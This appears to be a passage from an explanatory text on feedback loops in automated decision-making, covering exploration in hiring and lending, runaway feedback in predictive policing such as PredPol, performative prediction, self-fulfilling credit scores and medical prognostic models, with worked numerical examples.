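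Competitors may benefit from a firm's exploration without doing any themselves. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, someone who can watch another party explore can limit their total regret to a fixed amount, however long the process lasts. A bank that can look up its rivals' loans at a credit bureau is in a similar position, so every bank has a reason to let the others explore first. Komiyama and Noda propose a public subsidy for hiring from the group that firms know less about. If the subsidy ends once there is enough data, its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

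Exploration also raises a problem of consent, because few people applying for a job or a loan would expect to be part of an experiment. Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned early on, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, that systems that automatically experiment on people raise ethical questions that had received too little attention. Organisations can ask permission, but many people will not give it. When researchers invited French job seekers to take part in two trials of job recommendations, 18,947 of 102,314 agreed in 2022 and 30,973 of 150,000 in 2023, according to *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026). Volunteers may also differ from people who decline, which would bring back the selection problem that exploration is supposed to solve.

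Meyer (2015) replies that people object to experiments but readily accept untested policies, and that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing a policy on everyone based on intuition. An employer who installs a new screening model is already trying it out on every applicant, without a comparison group that would show whether it works. The argument is good where the person selected has little to lose, as with an interview, but much weaker for a loan that the lender expects to go bad.

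A refused application may slightly lower someone's credit score, but a default does far more damage, as *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) points out. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Under the UCB rule, that burden would fall mostly on groups with few past borrowers. The bonus gets them interviews in hiring, but in lending it could leave them with debts they can't repay. A lender could limit the harm by exploring only among applicants just below its cut-off, or by making only small exploratory loans. It would then learn little about people further down, or about how anyone would manage a larger loan.

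Equal treatment is the hardest objection to answer, because Ruth lost her interview to someone with a lower predicted chance of success. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) turn the objection into a rule that a weaker applicant must never have a higher chance of selection than a stronger one, even while the employer is still learning who is stronger. To follow it, the employer must treat applicants alike until the evidence separates them. Ruth's range of 0.28 to 0.32 overlaps with Clara's range of 0.19 to 0.35, so the two should have equal chances of an interview.

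The UCB rule breaks this requirement by always choosing Clara. An employer who always chose Ruth would break it too, since Clara may well be the better candidate. Meeting the requirement also slows learning. In the simplest case, with k groups of interchangeable applicants, the number of decisions needed before the choices become reasonably good grows with k³ instead of k. With ten groups, that means about 100 times as many decisions.

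Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries as fair, whether or not anyone learns from them. They adopt the philosopher John Broome's view that a slightly stronger claim to something scarce should bring a slightly better chance of getting it, without eliminating everyone else's chance. If the predictions measured the strength of each applicant's claim, Ruth would have a 53% chance of the interview and Clara 47%. A lottery with these odds answers Ruth's complaint better than the UCB rule does, and it still produces some evidence about people like Clara.

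Jain and colleagues add that a fixed ranking is especially unfair when many employers use the same one, because the same people are rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. If each employer had held its own weighted lottery, fewer people would have been rejected all ten times, and employers would have learned something about applicants none of them had interviewed.

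## Data feedback loops: when patrols produce the records that direct them

The fourth premise is that acting on predictions changes neither the records nor the outcomes. The part about records is most likely to fail in policing. A lender that turns down some type of applicant only stops receiving records about them. A police force also creates records, because officers write down the offences they come across where they patrol.

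Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, and each patrol finds five offences in either one. The police force sends six patrols to the first neighbourhood and four to the second, so its records show 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. If it divides next month's patrols in proportion to those records, it will send six and four again, and the new records will seem to confirm the decision. If it instead sends all ten patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences, next month's records will show 50 offences there and none in the other.

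In a *data feedback loop* like this one, a model's decisions determine which records an organisation collects, and the organisation then retrains the model on those records. A held-out test cannot reveal the loop, because the same patrols recorded the held-out offences. A model that forecast 50 offences in the first neighbourhood and none in the second would get a perfect score.

### Discovered and reported incidents

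The strength of the loop depends on how offences enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *discovered incidents*, which officers observe where the model sent them, from *reported incidents*, which residents call in. Burglaries usually enter the records because victims phone the police, whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas drug possession usually enters them because an officer finds the drugs.

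PredPol, the best-known forecasting product, used both kinds of record without distinguishing them. It grew out of research by the anthropologist P. Jeffrey Brantingham, the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi and others at the University of California, Los Angeles, as Whitcher, in *Quantifying Injustice*, explains. Their method treats crimes like earthquakes, which make further shocks nearby more likely for a while. The predicted rate of crime in a small square r on day t is

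λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ_r is the square's background rate and the sum runs over its past incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident leads to θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today adds 0.02 to the expected number of crimes tomorrow, and that addition halves about every seven days.

Race is not an input to PredPol's formula. The company argued that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", according to the news organisation The Markup (2021). But in a segregated city, location is a proxy feature for race. The formula also has no term for how many officers were in the square, so an incident counts the same whether a resident reported it or a patrol discovered it. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will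 be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen.

### The Oakland simulation

To check police records for bias, a researcher needs a measure of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) constructed one for drug use in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents that matches the census in age, sex, race, income and place of residence. They then used a national health survey to estimate how likely each resident was to use illegal drugs.

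Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white and low-income areas. West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011, and it kept flagging the areas that were already over-represented in those records. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

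So far there is no loop, because the simulated patrols add no records. The disparity comes entirely from the old records, as with any biased label. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and used the additional records in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted squares and elsewhere then grew wider than it had without the extra records.

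The 20% is an assumption, since nobody measured how much more crime Oakland's officers would have found. It also limits the distortion, because even a square that the algorithm targeted every day would end the year with only 1.2 times its real number of records. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a loop would push the forecasts in the wrong direction, but it does not show that the error would grow without limit.

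In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered the objection that the survey locates drug users at home, while the police find them in the street. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. This makes a 200-fold difference in offending very unlikely, though some real concentration of street dealing remains possible. The feedback result does not depend on the survey, because extra discoveries would distort even perfectly representative records.

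Another objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because an independent survey was available, and Lum argues that the lesson applies to any police records. It probably does for bias in the records, but the feedback finding is harder to extend to other crimes. Police mostly discover drug offences themselves, so a loop is most likely to form there.

### An urn model with equal crime rates

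Ensign and colleagues worked out the long-run outcome of such a loop using a model in which one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. The officer discovers an incident with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and adds a ball of that area's colour for each discovery. The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The first version of the model leaves out incidents that are reported to the police.

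Take an urn with six red balls and four black ones, and let the two areas have the same crime rate. The next ball to go in will be red with probability 0.6, which raises the red share to 7/11, and black with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 6/11. On average the new share is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Nothing pulls the share towards the correct value of 50%. Each new ball also changes the share less than the one before it, so the share wanders for a while and then settles.

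Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Area A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with six balls for area A and four for the other area, the distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so two cities with identical crime could easily end up sending 45% and 75% of their patrols to area A. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

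Real police forces start with far more records, so chance has less effect on each area's share of patrols, but that share is no closer to the area's true share of crime. If the urn starts with 600 red and 400 black balls, A's long-run share has a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points, and A will keep getting about 60% of the patrols. An officer who chose an area by tossing a coin each morning would eventually learn that the crime rates are equal.

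### When one area has slightly more crime

Now let the officer have a 10% chance of discovering an incident on a day in A and an 11% chance on a day in B. If x is the share of red balls, the next ball to go in will be red with probability

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

When the urn is evenly split, B receives 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4%, which matches its share of the crime. But those balls also raise B's share of the patrols, which leads to more discoveries in B. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it receives 54.8% of the new ones, and at 90% it receives 90.8%. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its existing share, so the split cannot stabilize until every patrol goes to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1.

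B does have more crime, so a force that only wanted to discover as many incidents as possible would send every patrol there, as the urn does. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that an area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. By that standard, a difference of one percentage point should not send every patrol to B. When it does, the people in A lose their patrols, and those in B undergo all of the stops and searches.

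The drift is also very slow if the force never discards a record. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11, so the ratio of black to red grows only as the eleventh root of the number of black balls. If both areas start with the same large number of records, B will need about 31 billion times its original number before it gets 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the result would look much like the case with equal crime rates, where the starting records determine how patrols are divided. The drift is faster if the software forgets old records, as PredPol does, because each new record then makes up a larger share of the total.

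For a more realistic test, Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the two areas with the most drug records, which started with 609 and 379 balls. They estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day from the survey, so the busier area should get 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, of the patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, its share of patrols converged to 100%.

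They also paired the busiest area with one chosen at random, which had almost two-thirds as much estimated drug use (2.36 incidents a day) but only 7 records, about 1% as many. The busiest area's correct share of patrols was 61.0%, but it had 98.9% of the starting records and again ended up with every patrol.

### How much reported incidents help

Real crime data usually include calls from residents, which arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let discovered incidents have a weight w_d in the data and reported ones a weight w_r, with the two adding up to 1, and suppose residents report incidents at the true crime rate. An average day then adds

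- x · w_d · λ_A + w_r · λ_A to the records for A, and
- (1 − x) · w_d · λ_B + w_r · λ_B to the records for B.

The urn settles when A's share of these additions equals x. Solving for x with the Oakland crime rates gives the following long-run shares for the busier of the two top areas.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Share of patrols to the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
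| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reported incidents weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it. The table supports this, but it also shows that the effect is small unless discovered incidents dominate. With equal weights, the error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 43 when there are no calls. The starting records also stop affecting the result, because calls keep coming in from both areas and eventually outnumber those records.

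PredPol's software may be less stable than the urn model. When Ensign and colleagues ran the same experiment with its algorithm, the forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next, and the algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

### Discounting records by patrol presence

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often officers patrol the area. If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, the force ignores a random 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. An average day then adds 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 to A's records and 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 to B's. Each amount is 0.09 times the area's crime rate, so the new records are in the same ratio as the crime rates. The same is true for any other split. The force keeps all the reported incidents, because patrols did not produce them.

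Giving discovered incidents less weight where patrols are heavier would achieve the same thing without discarding any. Survey statisticians do this when they have interviewed some groups at higher rates than others, and lenders similarly reweight borrowers to stand in for rejected applicants.

A police force could filter its data in this way without seeing the vendor's code. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the unfiltered forecasts did not settle on the correct shares, while the filtered ones fluctuated noisily around them.

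The correction assumes that an officer who spends a day in an area discovers crime there at the true rate. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers in B stop more people and so record twice as many offences per patrol. The correction would adjust for the number of patrols but not for how officers behave on them, so B would end up with two-thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if recorded incidents do not track true crime, and there is ample evidence that recorded drug offences do not.

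The filter also needs a record of where officers went. For its 2021 investigation, The Markup asked 38 police departments when officers had patrolled the places PredPol flagged, and only two supplied any data, according to its *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

### Systems that use only reported crime

If incidents that police discover themselves cause the loop, a force can leave them out of the data. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) argues that most systems that forecast where crime will happen already rely mainly on crimes the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault. Any remaining loop would then send police to places where residents are asking for help. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, gives a similar reason for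 forecasting violent crime, which is that its reporting depends less on whether police are around.

This works well against the runaway loop, as the first row of the table shows, but it does not make the records accurate. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, where victims in some districts are much less likely to go to the police. The models predicted too few hot spots in those districts, whatever the true level of crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) notes that this simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback. The bias in the simulation is fixed, so more years of data would neither worsen nor correct it.

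Policing may also affect how often people call the authorities. The Markup cites research in which heavier use of force in New York neighbourhoods led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for problems such as potholes. If victims of crime react similarly, heavy policing would reduce reported incidents, and a model would wrongly rate the area as having become safer.

Brantingham and colleagues also had evidence from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. On randomly chosen days an early version of PredPol's algorithm selected the boxes, and on the other days the division's crime analyst did. The officers did not know who or what had selected them. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

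For each whole division, the table shows the Black and Latino shares of all arrests of Black, Latino and White people. It also shows the number of arrests inside the boxes. In each pair, the first figure is for days with the analyst's map and the second is for days with the algorithm's.

| Division | Black share of arrests | Latino share of arrests | Arrests inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5%, 10.8% | 68.9%, 69.2% | 33, 61 |
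| North Hollywood | 14.9%, 14.9% | 57.4%, 57.5% | 34, 57 |
| Southwest | 66.4%, 67.3% | 29.7%, 30.0% | 102, 208 |

Neither the ethnic make-up of arrests nor their total number differed much between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had about two to three times as much reported crime, so arrests per reported crime were about the same or lower. In Southwest, arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 71 to 158, and their share of arrests there rose from 70% to 76%. Across the three divisions, however, such differences in share were small enough to be due to chance.

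The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst with this algorithm does not immediately change who gets arrested. It is much weaker evidence about bias in general, because the analysts worked from the police's own information, and comparing them with the algorithm would not reveal any bias the two shared. Brantingham and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the arrests were biased under both maps.

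The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop either. The maps alternated at random from day to day, so anything officers found on the algorithm's days went into the records that the analysts used afterwards, and the other way round. A loop would have affected both sets of maps. The trial does not contradict Lum and Isaac, then, since they studied drug records and Brantingham and colleagues studied forecasts of burglary and car crime. Brantingham and colleagues agree that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes where officers have discretion. (Brantingham and Mohler had both helped to develop PredPol's method, so they had an interest in the result.)

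Analysts can also create feedback loops through *hot spots policing*, the older practice of sending officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of hot spots policing and predictive policing in Baltimore, adding the officers' discoveries to the data. Both approaches became biased. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, fairer, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. With one set of crime records, from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm and a simpler mapping method both drifted towards sending more officers to White neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias evidently depends on a city's records, so Oakland's result may not hold elsewhere.

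A feedback loop can create hot spots even when crime is evenly spread. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Chapman and colleagues simulated crimes spread evenly and at random, and each day sent simulated police to the ten squares that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been the limit of ten squares rather than the algorithm, since ten squares have to be ranked highest even if all are equally risky.

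### How accurate PredPol's forecasts were

In the Los Angeles experiment, the algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did. With average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime.

The Markup found a much worse result in Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people. It checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018 against crime reports. Each forecast named a place, a type of crime and a police shift of about 11 hours. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. The match rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

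A low hit rate was inevitable, because the software made about 80 forecasts a day and the town never reported more than 22 crimes of any type in one day. Even if each of those 22 crimes had matched a different forecast, about 72% of that day's forecasts would have been wrong. A fair test would compare the software's hit rate with that of boxes chosen at random or by an experienced officer. If random boxes would have been right 0.05% of the time, the software was ten times better than chance but still nearly useless to a patrol, which would have had to visit more than 200 boxes to be in the right place once.

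Plainfield's police told The Markup that they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. Their data recorded visits to 129 of the 23,760 flagged locations, which officials attributed to coincidence in a small town. A feedback loop is unlikely to have developed there, since patrols that ignore the forecasts cannot produce records that confirm them. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. Nobody has yet measured a runaway loop in a working police force, so the case for them rests on mathematics and simulations. Few departments have kept, or at least shared, the patrol records needed to measure one.

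### Predictive policing in late 2026

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Los Angeles had stopped using its software in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, one of its first customers, banned predictive policing the same year. Geolitica's remaining customers moved to SoundThinking, a police technology company that had bought a rival product, HunchLab, in 2018. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. Forecasting where crime will happen still has defenders. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls the most transparent forms a natural extension of hot spots policing, but says police should confirm that the tools work.

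Federal agents have been using predictions about individual drivers. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that read licence plates across much of the United States. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Border Patrol agents then tip off local police, who stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener.

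*A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, September 2026) revealed that units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also analyse people's financial activity. One team prompted a stop of Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana in May. The officer told him that his licence plate was partly obstructed. Olson faces charges of driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. The agency has refused to disclose how it obtained the financial records, according to *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an article by the privacy campaign group EPIC.

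Contraband in a car is almost always a discovered incident, because police find it only by searching. If the results of these searches go back into the algorithm, it will learn about the kinds of driver it already flags and hardly anything about the rest. Estimates of its success conflict. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of the stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for, while a former official elsewhere knew of no seizures based on licence-plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched an innocent man's car said this happened nine times out of ten.

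The secrecy would also make a loop hard to correct. Olson learned about the federal tip only because a government document in his case mentioned it. If the official reason for a stop is an obstructed plate, an analyst using police reports cannot tell which discoveries came from the algorithm's tips, and so cannot discount them.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in Britain among systems in use. It warns of feedback where the data include offences that police discover by stopping and searching people. Police are likely to learn of a stabbing wherever it happens, but they mostly find people carrying knives by searching them. A model of stabbings would therefore be much less prone to a loop than one that also counted knives found in searches.

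Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictive policing systems that predict, solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so it does not apply to a police force that forecasts burglaries street by street, as PredPol's customers did, even if the force's own patrols supply most of the data.

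## Self-fulfilling predictions: when a score changes the outcome it predicts

The fourth premise also requires that acting on predictions does not change the outcomes themselves. Patrols affect which offences enter police records, but a bank's prediction can affect whether a borrower defaults. If the bank considers an applicant risky, it charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that makes the outcome it predicts more likely because people act on it.

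Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any influential forecast would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication, although it may bring about a bad outcome.

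### How retraining can settle on an inflated risk

Take a group of borrowers with identical records, of whom 10% would default at the lender's best interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. If the prediction is p, the default rate is

R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p.

The lender trains its first model on loans from a time when everyone paid the best rate, so the model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. Once the lender sets rates by that prediction, 15% default. Its analysts conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it. The new model predicts 15%, rates go up, and 17.5% default. Each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20%, where the process stops because R(0.20) = 0.20.

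The model is now perfectly calibrated, and a held-out test will confirm it, but half of the risk it predicts is its own effect. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 200 default, compared with 100 if everyone had paid the best rate. The lender cannot see this in its recent records, because a group whose risk was 20% at any interest rate would produce the same records. If each point of predicted risk raised the actual risk by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, retraining would end at 50%.

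### Stable models and optimal models

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave machine learning a general theory of such effects. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ be the numbers that training adjusts in a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an organisation uses that model. This distribution depends on θ, whereas standard theory assumes that it is the same whichever model is used.

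Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's error, or loss, on a case Z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it brings about, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would bring about.

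In the loan example, the stable model predicts 20%. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), its average loss is 0.16. If a model predicted zero risk for everyone, all borrowers would get the best rate, 10% would default, and the average loss would be 0.10. This second model is optimal even though its predictions are too low, but the stable model looks better to an analyst who checks calibration.

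An optimal model can also be much worse for borrowers. Suppose the group's default rate at the best interest rate is 30% instead of 10%. The stable prediction is then 60%, with a loss of 0.24. But if the lender predicts certain default and charges accordingly, 80% default and the loss falls to 0.20, the lowest possible. The loss is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when 80% of borrowers default than when 60% do. A model can achieve low performative risk through what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, or through *steering*, which means changing the world to make it easier to predict.

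Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If the loss is not curved or smooth enough, or the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. The paper also shows that when the response is weak, the stable and optimal models must be close together.

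The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But a borrower who defaulted because of last year's interest rates will not recover when the lender installs a new model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) points out that the theory also has no case in which nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. In the loan example, that effect is the rise in defaults from 10% to 20%, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

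More sophisticated tests of a model's predictions would not necessarily reveal whether the model is influencing the outcomes. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model can shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Credit scores and the 14-day rule

To measure how much of a credit score's accuracy is self-fulfilling, researchers need scores that change for reasons unrelated to the borrower's finances. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a rule about credit inquiries that causes such changes. When someone applies for a loan, the lender checks their credit report, and this inquiry can lower their score. The rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Someone who applies to two lenders just within that period is therefore counted as having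 one inquiry, while someone who takes slightly longer is counted as having two, even though their credit reports contain the same information.

Duarte and Fonseca compared people on either side of the cut-off. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but among people with earlier derogatory marks, such as missed payments, it raised the share who defaulted over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points.

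For people with such marks, Duarte and Fonseca conclude that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. For example, if those with low scores default 20 percentage points more often than those with high scores, the scores themselves account for at least 2.6 of those points. People with clean records may be protected because they can still borrow on decent terms after their scores drop by five points.

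The comparison would be misleading if careful borrowers, who might have defaulted less anyway, knew the rule and applied in time. But that would probably also have produced a difference among people with clean records, and there was none. The effect is large for such a small drop in score, and it cannot continue at the same rate for larger drops, because a drop of 100 points would then add 64 percentage points to the risk of default.

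How a scoring company measures success determines whether it has a reason to prevent the defaults its scores cause. Suppose a score divides 2,000 borrowers into two groups of 1,000. In the safer group, 10% default. In the riskier group, 20% would default at ordinary interest rates, but low scores make their credit more expensive, which raises the default rate to 30%.

| | Without the score's effect | With the score's effect |
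|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 300 | 400 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Average squared error of correct probabilities | 0.125 | 0.150 |

The AUC rises because all 100 extra defaults are among people the score had already ranked as riskier. The squared error gets worse because defaults are harder to predict in a group with a 30% risk than in one with a 20% risk. Duarte and Fonseca show that this holds in general. A company that wants accurate forecasts would try to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one that wants to separate defaulters from other borrowers would not, because the defaults its score causes improve the score's measured performance.

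Accurate forecasting is only a partial safeguard. Once a group's risk passes 50%, further defaults also make its outcomes more predictable, which reduces the squared error. Few lenders accept people with a risk that high, but doctors often treat patients whose chance of dying is above 50%.

### Medical models that rank well while patients do worse

When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. A prediction of early death can then come true because it led them to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has offered palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. However, fast-growing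 tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the first group but falls to 20% in the second. After the hospital adopts the model, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, and 200 more of them die within six months. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients predicted to die sooner are now even more likely to do so.

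van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if it leaves some group of patients worse off than before. They prove that if doctors treat only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment harms nobody's chances, the AUC cannot fall. Whether patients gain or lose depends on what the hospital did before. If it treated everyone, some patients lose an effective treatment. If it treated no one, some patients gain one, and the AUC rises in that case as well.

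| Whom doctors treat when using the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only in a simple setting with two types of patient, the same treatment for everyone beforehand and no change in the mix of patients. In that setting, models can be harmful even without unusual treatments. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

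Calibration is more informative, because checking it would reveal that something had changed. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived once doctors followed it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because either doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed the treatment only for patients on whom it had no effect.

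A hospital that finds the error may retrain the model. The new version will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That prediction will be well calibrated, like the lender's prediction of 20% default, and it will give doctors even more reason to withhold the treatment that would have doubled those patients' chances.

The same thing can happen in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule against offering ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of failing lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold, their survival may worsen because they no longer get the treatment. The hospital will then not notice if the technology improves enough to help them.

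A prediction can also prevent doctors from learning whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes *transformative* prophecies, which change the outcome, from *operative* ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors switch off life support because they expect a patient to die, the patient dies whether or not continued support would have saved them. The hospital's records look the same whether the prophecy was transformative or operative.

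*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but doctors may have treated those patients because they saw signs of hope that the records omit, so the new model could be too optimistic about other patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in which only some clinicians have access to the model. If the two groups of patients are alike at the start, the difference in their outcomes shows how using the model affects patients, which accuracy measures cannot show.

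### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Predictions can also be *self-defeating*, meaning that people respond in a way that makes the outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic forecasts, since drivers can fill a road that was predicted to be quiet. In medicine, this is often the goal. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high risk of a heart attack prescribes treatment to reduce that risk.

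A hypothetical model assigns a 40% risk of a heart attack to 1,000 patients and a 10% risk to another 1,000, and both estimates are correct. Its AUC is 0.70. Doctors then treat everyone in the high-risk group, which reduces their risk to 10%. The model has helped to prevent about 300 heart attacks, but its AUC is now 0.50, no better than guessing, and it overestimates the treated patients' risk fourfold.

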